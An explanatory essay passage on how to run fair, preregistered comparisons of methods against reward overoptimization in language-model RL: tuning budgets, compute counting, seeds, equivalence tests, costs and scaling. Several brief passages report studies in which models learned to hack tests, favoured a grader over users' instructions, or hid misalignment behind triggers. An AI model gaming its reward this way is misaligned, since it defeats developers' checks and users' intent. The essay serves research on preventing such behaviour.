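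Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, to avoid such disputes by having researchers submit their methods to a common test. In most papers, the people who propose a method also choose and tune its baselines, whereas in a competition they have to beat versions submitted by teams who were trying to win. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first AlgoPerf competition. AlgoPerf is probably the closest working model for a preregistered comparison of training methods.

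| Choice | AlgoPerf's rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Eight known tasks, such as translation and speech recognition, plus six altered versions drawn after teams submitted their code |
| Hardware | One type of machine with eight V100 GPUs |
| Measure | Time to reach a target score on validation data |
| Tuning with outside help | Five settings from a range or list that the team supplies, the same for every task |
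| Tuning without outside help | One run, with any tuning counted in the training time and three times the time limit |
| Repeats | Five, with different seeds; the median counts |

Each of the two tuning rules had its own contest. The first rule simulates a developer who can train five models in parallel, and the second simulates a developer with one machine.

For each task, the organizers tried 200 settings for each of four common optimizers, reran the best setting 20 times with new seeds, and used the median result as the target. A target taken from the best single run would have partly reflected luck.

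Each entry's overall score was the share of tasks it finished within a given multiple of the fastest entry's time, averaged over all multiples from 1 to 4. This rewards reliability more than occasional speed. An entry that was fastest on half the tasks and failed the rest would score 0.5, while one that took twice the fastest time on every task would score 0.67.

Ten teams took part. Distributed Shampoo won the contest with outside tuning, training models about 28% faster on average than the organizers' baseline. In the other contest, Schedule Free AdamW was about 8% faster than a separate baseline, and every other entry was slower. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of them.

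The choice of score mattered for some entries. CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average speed but eighth by the official score, because it earned a valid time on only four tasks. The organizers had already published the scoring rule, so nobody could choose between these rankings afterwards. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was more secure and stayed first in all but one case when the organizers removed the tasks one at a time.

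The competition took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machines, equivalent to one GPU running for 45 years. The organizers had already cut the tries per method from 20 to 5 and shortened some time limits. They made all these changes before the submission deadline, so no entrant's results could have influenced them.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also suggest dropping the altered tasks, which took a lot of work and barely changed the ranking, although including them may have discouraged teams from tailoring methods to the known tasks. They would use three repeats instead of five, which would save 40% of the compute. They note that entrants could tell from the published targets and time limits roughly how long to train and what score was achievable, but a developer with a new problem doesn't have that information.

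Some organizers also competed, which is a more awkward problem. Four of the people who analysed the results had helped write Google's entries, and a fifth was on the team behind Distributed Shampoo. The public rules and code limit how much an organizer could favour an entry, but a disputed comparison of mitigations would be more convincing if its organizers had not entered methods of their own.

Some contests cost less to run. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a public one that fixes a small language model and its data and lets people change only the optimizer and related settings. Entrants try to reach a target error in as few training steps as possible, and a winning entry's lead must exceed a statistical threshold so that nobody can win by trying random seeds until one does well by chance.

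A comparison of mitigations could copy most of AlgoPerf's tuning rules, but not its measure, the time taken to reach a target. Dahl and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it might need a different way of evaluating methods, and reward overoptimization does need one. If timing stopped when a policy reached a target gold reward, the run would end before any decline in that reward began, and even a policy trained without a mitigation could win.

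### Shared settings or equal tuning?

Giving all mitigations the same learning rate, KL coefficient and number of steps is the simplest way to treat them alike, but it can heavily favour one method. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would be suboptimal for at least one of them.

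The same problem arises with the bounded reward of Fu and colleagues. Suppose an ordinary policy can raise its reward by 4 points over the reference answer by moving 10 nats from the starting model. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 1 point, so the policy still gains 3. Under a bounded reward, the same improvement raises the score only from 0.50 to 0.98, and this gain of 0.48 is less than the penalty. The bounded policy will stay closer to the starting model and probably overoptimize less, but this may be due to the coefficient rather than the bounded reward.

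Equal tuning means that each method gets the same resources, which a plan can define as tries or compute, to find its own best settings. An equal number of tries is easier to check, but it favours methods whose runs take more compute and methods with few settings. Twenty tries may cover a KL coefficient thoroughly but will barely explore five interacting settings. Favouring methods with few settings is reasonable if the goal is to find which method works best for a developer with a small budget, since ease of tuning is part of what makes a method useful.

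In ordinary papers, tuning is rarely this symmetrical. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than its baselines. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) illustrates how choices on each side can affect a comparison. Wu and Tang reduce the reward for answers when the model's internal activations suggest that it is taking a shortcut. They chose the strength of this penalty using results from one of their two test models. One of the methods they compared it with used another language model as a judge and based the penalty on its verdicts. They deliberately asked the judge only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator. A developer who didn't know what kind of cheating to expect might use such a general prompt, but the comparison doesn't measure how well a judge with a tuned prompt would do. The result on the second model is better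 evidence for their own method, because they hadn't used that model to choose the penalty's strength.

### Counting compute and preference data

Mitigations also use different amounts of compute in a single run. A plan should count at least these costs:

- preference labels, including any that a method uses for tuning or for deciding when to stop;
- training the reward models;
- running the reward models on every answer during policy training;
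- generating answers and updating the policy;
- any use of the gold reward or another strong check before the final evaluation.

In an invented example, the policy and the ordinary reward model have 1 billion parameters each. The developer has 50,000 preference pairs and trains the policy on 300,000 answers of similar length. One unit is the compute needed to run a model of that size over 100,000 answers. As a rough rule, compute grows in proportion to a model's size, and training on an answer takes three times as much compute as running the model over it.

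| | One reward model | Ensemble of five | One model five times larger | Five models averaged into one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Scoring answers | 3 | 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 |
| Generating answers, KL penalty and policy updates | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 21 | 45 | 45 | 33 |

The ensemble needs more than twice as much compute as a single reward model. If it performs better, that may be because its five models disagree about bad answers, as its supporters think, or because extra reward-model compute helps in any form. The second explanation is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models lost less gold reward to overoptimization. The baseline should therefore be one reward model with five times as many parameters as each ensemble member, trained on the same labels. If the large model does as well, a developer with this budget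 doesn't need the ensemble.

The ensemble might well win this comparison, because a larger reward model can still learn that people prefer lists, and it doesn't indicate when its scores are uncertain. But five models trained on the same data may share that error, and the larger model might assess the answers better. The comparison should also include the ordinary reward model, to show how much the extra compute improves the results.

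The right baseline depends on the method's total compute. In this example, weight averaging uses 33 units, the same as a single reward model with 3 billion parameters. If a model family doesn't include the required size, researchers can test the nearest sizes above and below it.

Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from ensembles whose members they had pretrained separately. Pretraining five models takes far more compute than the table shows, while downloading them takes almost none. The larger reward model also has to be pretrained, so a plan should count pretraining compute for both the ensemble and the larger model, or for neither.

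The difference in compute also affects tuning. Once the reward models are trained, each try takes 18 units with a single reward model and 30 with the ensemble. Twenty tries with the ensemble take 615 units, including reward-model training, and the same budget allows 34 tries with a single reward model. By the formula at the start of this section, having 34 tries instead of 20 raises the expected best score by about 0.2 standard deviations.

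The same number of operations can take different amounts of time, depending on the type of work and the software. Models generate answers one token at a time, which uses GPUs inefficiently, so generation usually takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. When Kasimbeg and colleagues prepared the same tasks in two programming frameworks, speeds differed by up to 60% until they adopted newer features. Researchers could set the budget in operations in their plan and also report the hours taken on a specified machine.

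Preference labels need their own budget, because people produce them and no fixed rate converts their work into compute. If a method sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 pairs to decide when to stop, its reward model should train on the other 45,000. Under Aouad and colleagues' square-root-log law, this would reduce the achievable reward by only about 0.5%, so a useful stopping signal could easily be worth the labels.

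### Early stopping as a baseline

Early stopping is a demanding baseline because it needs no new algorithm and reduces training compute. But it can look much better or worse than it would be in practice, depending on how experimenters decide when to stop.

Take the invented ordinary run from the previous section, and suppose that a new mitigation ends with a gold reward of 1.30.

| Baseline | Gold reward | Does the mitigation at 1.30 win? |
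|---|---|---|
| No early stopping, 2,000 steps | −1.51 | Yes, by 2.81 |
| Stop at a fixed 16 nats, 800 steps | 1.23 | Yes, by 0.07 |
| Stop at the highest gold reward, about 540 steps | 1.36 | No, it loses by 0.06 |

The first baseline is too weak because any developer can stop early. The last is too strong because it uses the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have during training. The result at the gold peak is still worth reporting as an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve on that run.

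A fair stopping rule uses only information available to a developer. Experimenters could stop training when the training reward levels off, as Fu and colleagues did, when too many answers look unusual by Miao and colleagues' measure, or when the KL divergence reaches a value chosen on a different dataset. They could also stop when a second reward model, trained on labels not used to train the first, no longer gives higher scores. They should fix the rule, including any threshold, before they look at the gold curve for the new dataset.

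The same restriction has to apply to the mitigations. If researchers use the gold reward to choose a KL coefficient or an ensemble's variance weight, they give that method information they denied to early stopping. Constrained optimization, however, needs gold scores to find its target, so a plan could allow every method the same number of gold scores on a separate set of prompts. Early stopping could use its share to set a threshold.

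### New methods that nobody knows how to tune

Developers of a new method may object that equal budgets favour old ones. Researchers have spent years learning which KL coefficients work, so 20 tries at tuning a KL penalty start from a good range. With a new method, most of those tries may go to finding out which settings matter. Dodge and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure how much past experience has narrowed the search for a familiar model, and doubt that any simple method would make such comparisons fair.

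AlgoPerf lets each team choose the range of settings for its own method and caps how many the organizers will try. A team that knows its method well can submit a narrow range or a list of exact settings. An earlier study of optimizers chose the ranges itself, based on the original papers, so critics could object that it had not shown the methods at their best.

This doesn't limit how much a team tunes before it submits. Dahl and colleagues think this tuning is nearly impossible to measure, and argue that it does no harm if the resulting settings also work on new tasks. A comparison of mitigations would therefore need preference data and a reward model that none of the teams had used. Otherwise a team could spend months finding the best settings for a well-known dataset and submit them as a list of 20.

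Someone also has to tune the baselines just as hard. The KL penalty and early stopping have no inventors to defend them, and a team promoting a rival method has little reason to make them work well. AlgoPerf shows how much this can matter. Its organizers worked extensively on their baseline, an optimizer closely related to AdamW, but a Google team's entry that essentially chose between that optimizer and other standard ones was 11% faster. Sceptics of new mitigations would be good people to tune the baselines because they expect simple methods to do just as well.

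Under a cap, a method can still lose because its developers have not yet learned to use it. An expected-performance curve would help readers spot this. If the new method's score is still rising at 20 tries while the baseline's has levelled off, the new method might win with a larger budget. The curve can't predict that result, but it would justify a second registered comparison with a higher cap.

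## A worked registration with runs, decision rules and cost

The plan below brings these choices together in a single registration. It is an illustration: the teams, predictions and results are invented, although the cost of a training run comes from a published experiment. The plan asks three questions:

- Does an ensemble of reward models beat a tuned KL penalty?
- Does bounded reward shaping beat a tuned KL penalty?
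- Does a tuned KL penalty beat early stopping?

### Teams, setup and predictions

Each of the four methods has a team of supporters who choose its settings. A neutral fifth team writes the shared code, does all the training and analyses the results. All five teams approve the plan before training starts, which makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the test later.

The policy has 4 billion parameters and trains with PPO for 200 steps. The ensemble has five reward models with 0.6 billion parameters each, while each of the other three methods uses one reward model with 3 billion, so all four methods use the same compute to score answers. A larger gold model labels the preference data and judges the final answers.

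The ensemble, shaping and penalty teams each get 12 tuning runs on one preference dataset, where they can see gold scores. They then submit their settings, and the neutral team applies these unchanged to a second, private dataset. The early-stopping team gets no tuning runs and instead uses the penalty team's runs to choose a KL divergence at which to stop. If the early-stopping team is right that a penalty only halts the policy sooner, runs with and without a penalty follow the same curve, so the stopping point should carry over to runs without one.

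The primary outcome is the win rate, the share of 2,500 test prompts on which the gold model scores the trained model's answer above the starting model's. The trained model is the last checkpoint for every method except early stopping, which uses the checkpoint at the chosen divergence.

The runs without a penalty continue to step 200 anyway, to check whether overoptimization occurred. If their average win rate falls less than 4 points below its peak, there was little overoptimization to prevent. The comparison could then show which method gives better answers, but not which protects better against overoptimization.

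Each team records the difference it expects and the probability of a "win", which the plan defines below.

| Comparison | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble minus KL penalty | Ensemble team: 6 points, 75% chance of a win | Penalty team: 0 points, 15% chance |
| Shaping minus KL penalty | Shaping team: 5 points, 70% chance | Penalty team: 1 point, 20% chance |
| KL penalty minus early stopping | Penalty team: 5 points, 65% chance | Stopping team: 0 points, 10% chance |

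### How many seeds each method needs

Runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of those scores and Δ the true difference between two methods that the researchers want to be able to detect. The number of runs per method is then roughly

n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 2 is there because both methods' scores vary, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning for language models on small budgets, measured a σ of about 5 points. With that σ, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

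The formula treats σ as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, the smallest difference they can detect is larger. Making three comparisons increases it further, because the plan divides the 5% significance level among them and tests each at 1.67% (the Bonferroni correction). The correction remains valid even though all three comparisons involve the KL penalty, and poor results for the penalty by chance could make both new methods look good.

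The table gives the smallest true difference that a t-test detects with 80% power, as a multiple of σ.

| Seeds per method | One comparison | Three comparisons, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 σ | 4.2 σ |
| 5 | 2.0 σ | 2.5 σ |
| 8 | 1.5 σ | 1.8 σ |
| 16 | 1.0 σ | 1.2 σ |

The plan assumes that σ is 2 points and is designed to detect a difference of 4 points. The formula gives four seeds per method. Allowing for the correction and the small sample raises this to seven. The plan uses eight because showing that two methods are about equally good takes slightly more seeds.

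Three seeds are enough only for very large effects, such as the difference in final hacking rates that Li and colleagues found between low-pass auditing and auditing in random order (p = 0.010 in a test across seeds). They also compared low-pass auditing with a method that audits single answers and enlarges each correction. Low-pass auditing led in correctness during training in all three seeds, by 4.5, 11.1 and 7.7 points, but the p-value was 0.055.

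Experiments in which runs either succeed or fail completely need even more seeds. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a monitor ended either with no hacking or with a rate of 40 to 60%. Even if all three runs of one method fail and all three runs of another succeed, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10, so three seeds per method can never reach the 5% level on this test. With eight seeds per method, five failures against none gives p = 0.026.

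Chance can also produce an apparent difference where none exists. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared an algorithm with itself on a simulated running task, using five seeds for each side, and got p = 0.031. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and found that they differed over the whole training curve with p = 0.0016.

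### Estimating the spread between seeds

The assumed σ of 2 points could easily be wrong, because published values vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about 4.4 points for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the effect of any data or recipe change tested. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to programming, found 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 with 32 billion. In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs of a model that learned to locate items on a screen differed by at most 0.9 points, but this excludes variation from earlier training because all three started from the same partly trained checkpoint.

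A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of σ. With six runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The required number of seeds grows with the square of σ, so the largest plausible number is about 15 times the smallest. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, bases its seed requirements on six runs and therefore describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One requirement was 94 seeds, which the researchers interpreted as "more than anyone will train". Colas and his co-authors show that an unlucky five-run pilot could lead researchers to plan 7 runs per method when they need 17. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs.

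The neutral team checks σ after the first four seeds of each method, because twenty pilot runs would add almost a third to the cost of this plan. It calculates the spread within each method and pools the four results, but doesn't look at the differences between methods. If σ is above 2.2 points, the team adds seeds, up to 12 per method, which is enough for a σ of about 2.8. Because the decision doesn't depend on which method is ahead, it has almost no effect on the false-positive rate.

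Researchers can sometimes reduce σ instead of adding runs. Verma found that a version of training that stores weights in four bits had about a third of the usual spread, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 6. But a lower spread doesn't mean better results. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that this version matched the quality of ordinary training, and later retracted the claim.

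### Why more prompts cannot replace more seeds

Testing a trained model on more prompts costs much less than training another one, but the extra prompts only make that one model's score more precise.

In the plan, σ is 2 points, which combines an error of about 1 point from scoring a model on 2,500 prompts with about 1.7 points of variation from training (√(1² + 1.7²) ≈ 2). With one run per method, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 2.5, and no number of prompts could bring it below 2.4. Eight runs per method with the original 2,500 prompts would reduce it to 1.0.

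Li and colleagues' results show how misleading intervals based on prompts alone can be. They checked every answer that passed the weak test and trained models with two different rewards for a caught hack. The model tried to hack more often when a caught hack earned the same reward as an honest failure. The difference was 42.9 points in one seed, 1.8 in another and 15.1 in the third. Intervals based on training prompts excluded zero in each seed, and the narrowest ran from 0.9 to 3.0 points. Running just that seed would have given a precise but unrepresentative estimate. Across the three seeds, the average difference was 19.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −32 to 72 (p = 0.24).

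Each seed in the plan gets newly trained reward models, so that the eight runs don't all share one model's errors. Within each seed, three of the methods share a reward model. The analysis ignores this, which should make the intervals slightly too wide, if anything.

### Win, loss, equivalence and inconclusive

A p-value above 5% doesn't show that two methods are equally good, since a small or noisy experiment will often give one even when they differ. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can show a difference of exactly zero, but researchers can test whether a difference is too small to matter. They first have to choose the smallest difference of interest. For lower back pain, doctors use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients begin to report feeling slightly better. The plan sets the smallest difference of interest at 4 percentage points,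 close to the 4.4-point lead that Fu and colleagues reported for bounded shaping after one epoch.

An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference as large as the chosen limit, rather than no difference, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The common version, which *Equivalence Tests* describes, does this once for each direction, here +4 and −4 points. If researchers can reject both differences, they can treat the methods as practically equivalent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives a simpler way to apply the test at the 5% level, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

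The plan uses a 98.3% interval for every verdict. This matches the corrected 1.67% level for wins and losses and is stricter than an equivalence test requires. With eight seeds and a σ of 2, the interval extends about 2.7 points on either side of the estimate.

| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Win | The whole interval is above 0, and part of it is at or above 4 | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| Loss | The whole interval is below 0, and part of it is at or below −4 | −6.5 to −1.1 |
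| Equivalence | The whole interval lies between −4 and 4 | −2.2 to 3.2 |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 0 and reaches 4 or −4 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

Every interval fits exactly one row. An interval from 0.2 to 3.5 counts as equivalence, because the difference is probably real but too small to matter. A win means the method is better, though not necessarily by 4 points.

These rules work well when the true difference is either large or zero. If it is 4 points, there is about an 88% chance of declaring a win. If it is zero, there is about a 76% chance of declaring equivalence. If it is 2 points, the result will be inconclusive about half the time, and settling such cases would require many more seeds.

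The neutral team calculates the intervals with Welch's t-test, which allows one method's results to vary more than the other's. Colas and colleagues prefer it to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. When they compared an algorithm with itself using fewer than ten runs, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Stopping the comparison early

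Researchers could save compute by testing for a difference after four seeds and continuing only if the result is unclear. But if they use the usual 5% threshold for both the early and final tests, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. With five equally spaced tests, it is about 14%.

A sequential design avoids this by dividing the permitted error between the tests in advance. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice for two tests, requires a p-value below about 0.5% halfway through and below 4.8% at the end, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. *AdaStop* (2023) presents a sequential design for ranking several reinforcement learning methods at once. It uses the results so far to determine whether more runs are needed, and controls the error for the whole set of comparisons. It covers only one task at a time, which would be enough here.

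The example plan doesn't use early stopping of this kind. With four seeds per method, a p-value below 0.005 requires a difference of about 6 points, even before correcting for three comparisons. Stopping halfway would save at most 16 training runs. An early test makes more sense when runs are expensive or one method may be far better.

### What the plan costs

A run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. The ensemble, shaping and penalty teams each have 12 tuning runs and 8 final runs, for a total of 60 runs and 720 GPU-hours. Early stopping reuses the penalty team's tuning runs but needs eight final runs without a penalty. Applying the early-stopping rule to the final penalty runs would require no extra runs, but both sides of that comparison would include a penalty.

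| Item | Number | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs for three methods | 36 | 432 |
| Final runs for the same methods | 24 | 288 |
| Final runs without a penalty | 8 | 96 |
| Scoring answers during training | 68 runs | about 120 |
| Training reward models | 18 sets | about 190 |
| Total | | about 1,130 |

The last two items use the rough compute rules from the previous section and assume 50,000 preference pairs. The 18 sets consist of a single reward model and an ensemble for tuning, and the same pair for each of the eight final seeds. If σ is higher than expected, going from eight to twelve seeds would add about 300 GPU-hours.

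Some runs in the same project each used five H200s for about 3.5 hours and cost around $60, or about $3.40 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 60 runs cost about $2,500 and the whole plan about $3,900. Rental prices change, so a registration should give its budget in GPU-hours, along with the current price.

The true cost could be much higher. The published runs trained only a small set of added weights and used GRPO, which needs no critic. The plan uses PPO, which has to train one, because Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO. The neutral team should time one run before the teams sign the plan. Even if each run took twice as long, the researchers' salaries would probably cost more than the GPUs.

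### What to cut if only a third is affordable

Spreading a third of the 68 runs, about 22, evenly across the methods would leave each with two or three final seeds after even a little tuning. With three seeds per method and three corrected comparisons, the test could reliably detect only differences above 8 points, so most results would be inconclusive.

It is better to drop two of the questions and keep the comparison of the KL penalty with early stopping, because it shows which simple baseline a new method should have to beat. This comparison needs 22 runs (six for tuning and 16 final ones) and 264 GPU-hours, excluding the reward models. A single comparison needs no correction, so a 95% interval is enough and extends only 2.1 points on either side. The main drawback, apart from losing the other two questions, is that the penalty gets half as much tuning.

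Shorter runs are another option. If each run took two hours on one GPU, like those of Li and colleagues, 68 runs would take 136 GPU-hours. But their runs started from a checkpoint that already hacked, and an experiment with that design can't show whether a method prevents hacking from developing. Sharing a checkpoint also hides some of the variation between seeds.

### Crashes, bugs and changes to the plan

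The registration also needs rules for things that go wrong, because researchers who already know the scores may be tempted to excuse a bad run.

- If hardware fails, the neutral team restarts the run from its last checkpoint with the same seed and records the failure.
- If training becomes unstable or the model's answers turn to nonsense, the run still counts, and the team scores it like any other. Suppose seven runs have win rates of 70% and one collapses to 30%. The average is 65%, but excluding the collapsed run would raise it to 70%, a change larger than the smallest difference of interest.
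- If someone finds a bug before the results are known, the neutral team fixes it and repeats every run that it affected. If someone finds it afterwards, the team does the same but publishes both sets of results. It also checks the other methods for similar bugs.
- The neutral team records each deviation with its date, its reason and who had seen which results. It deposits every version of the plan with an outside registry.
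- The teams can run any exploratory analysis they like if they label it as such, but it can't change a verdict.

The plan specifies two secondary analyses. One uses saved checkpoints to compare runs with and without the KL penalty at equal KL divergence. The other reports the best checkpoint of each run.

### Two possible results

In both invented results below, the runs without a penalty lost more than 4 points after their peak, so there was overoptimization to prevent. The figures are differences in win rate with 98.3% intervals.

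| Comparison | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble minus KL penalty | 5.1 (2.4 to 7.8): win | 2.2 (−0.5 to 4.9): inconclusive |
| Shaping minus KL penalty | 0.6 (−2.1 to 3.3): equivalence | −4.6 (−7.3 to −1.9): loss |
| KL penalty minus early stopping | 0.9 (−1.8 to 3.6): equivalence | 4.4 (1.7 to 7.1): win |

**Result A.** The penalty team has to concede that the ensemble gave better answers. It can't attribute the win to extra scoring compute, because its own reward model used just as much. The ensemble team had put the chance of an ensemble win at 75% and the penalty team at 15%, so the odds in favour of the ensemble team's claim rise by a factor of five. An observer who started at 50% would now be at 83%. But the ensemble team can't claim the same advantage with human preference labels, which may contain errors that all five reward models learn.

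The shaping team has to concede that its method had no worthwhile advantage over a tuned penalty here, though shaping did no worse. The penalty team has to accept that early stopping did about as well as its method. A developer in this setting could therefore stop training early and save the remaining compute.

**Result B.** Neither side has to concede anything about the ensemble. The plan does not allow its supporters to call 2.2 points a promising trend, or the penalty team to say that there was no difference. The teams could register a second study with 16 new seeds per method, which would narrow the interval to about 1.8 points on either side. Adding seeds to the first study until the verdict changes would be a mistake, because it would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

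The shaping team has to concede that its method did worse, even though the team chose the settings. Its KL coefficient may have suited the tuning dataset but not the new one, but a developer using the method on new data would face the same difficulty. If the team changes the method, it needs a new test, and the result still stands for the registered version.

The early-stopping team has to concede that its rule did worse in practice than a tuned penalty. The secondary analyses determine whether it must also give up its explanation of how the penalty works. If penalized and unpenalized runs have similar gold scores at equal KL divergence, the team can keep its explanation, and it probably stopped training at the wrong point. If the penalized runs score clearly higher at equal divergence, the penalty does more than stop training early, and the result would also count against Gao and colleagues'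 finding.

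## Whether small-model results hold for frontier models

The invented registration would test a policy with 4 billion parameters after 200 training steps. A company training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could accept the result and still see no reason to act on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, about 8,000 times as many as one run in the plan. Frontier training also uses longer tasks and other kinds of reward. A small model may never find an exploit that a frontier model would find, so a mitigation could pass every registered test only because the model was too weak to find the exploit. Running more seeds would make the small-model result more precise, but would not show whether it holds for a frontier model.

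This objection combines differences in model size, amount of optimization and kind of reward. The evidence on each is quite different.

### Model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tested them on grade-school mathematics. This paper is separate from the auditing study by Li, Wang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't use a reference model.

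| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

Anyone forecasting from the three smaller sizes would have put SimPO last at 7 billion parameters, but it came first.

Much of the reversal that Li attributes to model size may come from the scoring, which accepted answers in only one format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted other formats. At 7 billion parameters, that grader would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

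Li also trained only a small set of added weights in the 7-billion-parameter runs. This made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li lacked the hardware to check it at 7 billion. All the methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. A software bug had made runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter results still show no variation between seeds. The results are therefore weak evidence that size caused the reversal, though the reversal is still a good reason to test at several sizes.

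Other results are more encouraging. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner than the smaller one. The square-root-log law of Aouad and colleagues fitted three sizes of proxy, although one 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. A model's prediction error after pretraining predicted well how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. But the reward depended only on whether the moves were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mitigation's benefit is equally predictable. Gains can also shrink as models get larger, as they did for the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested.

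### Amount of optimization

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

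For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A forecast for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also held when its training was extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02 for the curve's ceiling.

The best method can change as training continues. In this invented example, both methods start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 55% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 65% and a C_mid of 3,000.

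| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 | 48.0% | 45.7% |
| 6,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16,000 | 52.9% | 57.9% |
| 100,000 | 54.7% | 63.7% |

Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but led to higher scores later. A comparison that ended early would have favoured the wrong setting.

Their forecasts covered only a doubling or tripling of compute, and each was based on the early part of the same model's run. They left predicting large models from small ones to future work. Their fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run, which is more than the whole invented plan would use. Shen and colleagues also warn that a short run can't reliably identify the ceiling, because the curve flattens only after very long training.

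The formula is also unsuitable for overoptimization because it can only rise towards a ceiling, while gold reward can fall. Early results may give little warning of this decline. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d), the gold reward at 1 nat equals a, whatever the value of b. Two methods with the same a would have the same gold reward at that point, even if one later lost all its gains. To forecast the decline, researchers need measurements from much further along the curve.

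There is some evidence that the problem gets worse with more training. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, cites joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In that work, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

### Kind of reward

The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, discussed earlier, is closer to real training than the gold-reward experiments. They gave a model information about reward hacking and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the tests and began to misbehave in other situations. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Inoculation prompting, preventing the hacks,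 and making the safety training more varied all reduced the wider misbehaviour.

These results show that researchers can test mitigations on realistic rewards, and that success in chat may not carry over to longer tasks. They don't rank methods for reducing overoptimization of a learned reward model. Apparent success may also depend on the situations tested. According to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), "common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers."

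Even a change of test can nearly remove a difference between methods. In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the five main methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on grade-school math problems but by only 0.5 points on competition math, where SimPO rose from last to second. There is little direct evidence on how mitigations rank on current frontier models, because public head-to-head comparisons are hard to find.

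### Registering a forecast for a larger model

Researchers can test whether a result holds at another model size by comparing the methods at three sizes, registering a predicted ranking for a fourth, and only then training the fourth. Such a prediction would have failed for Li's data, and registering it would have made the failure as visible as a success.

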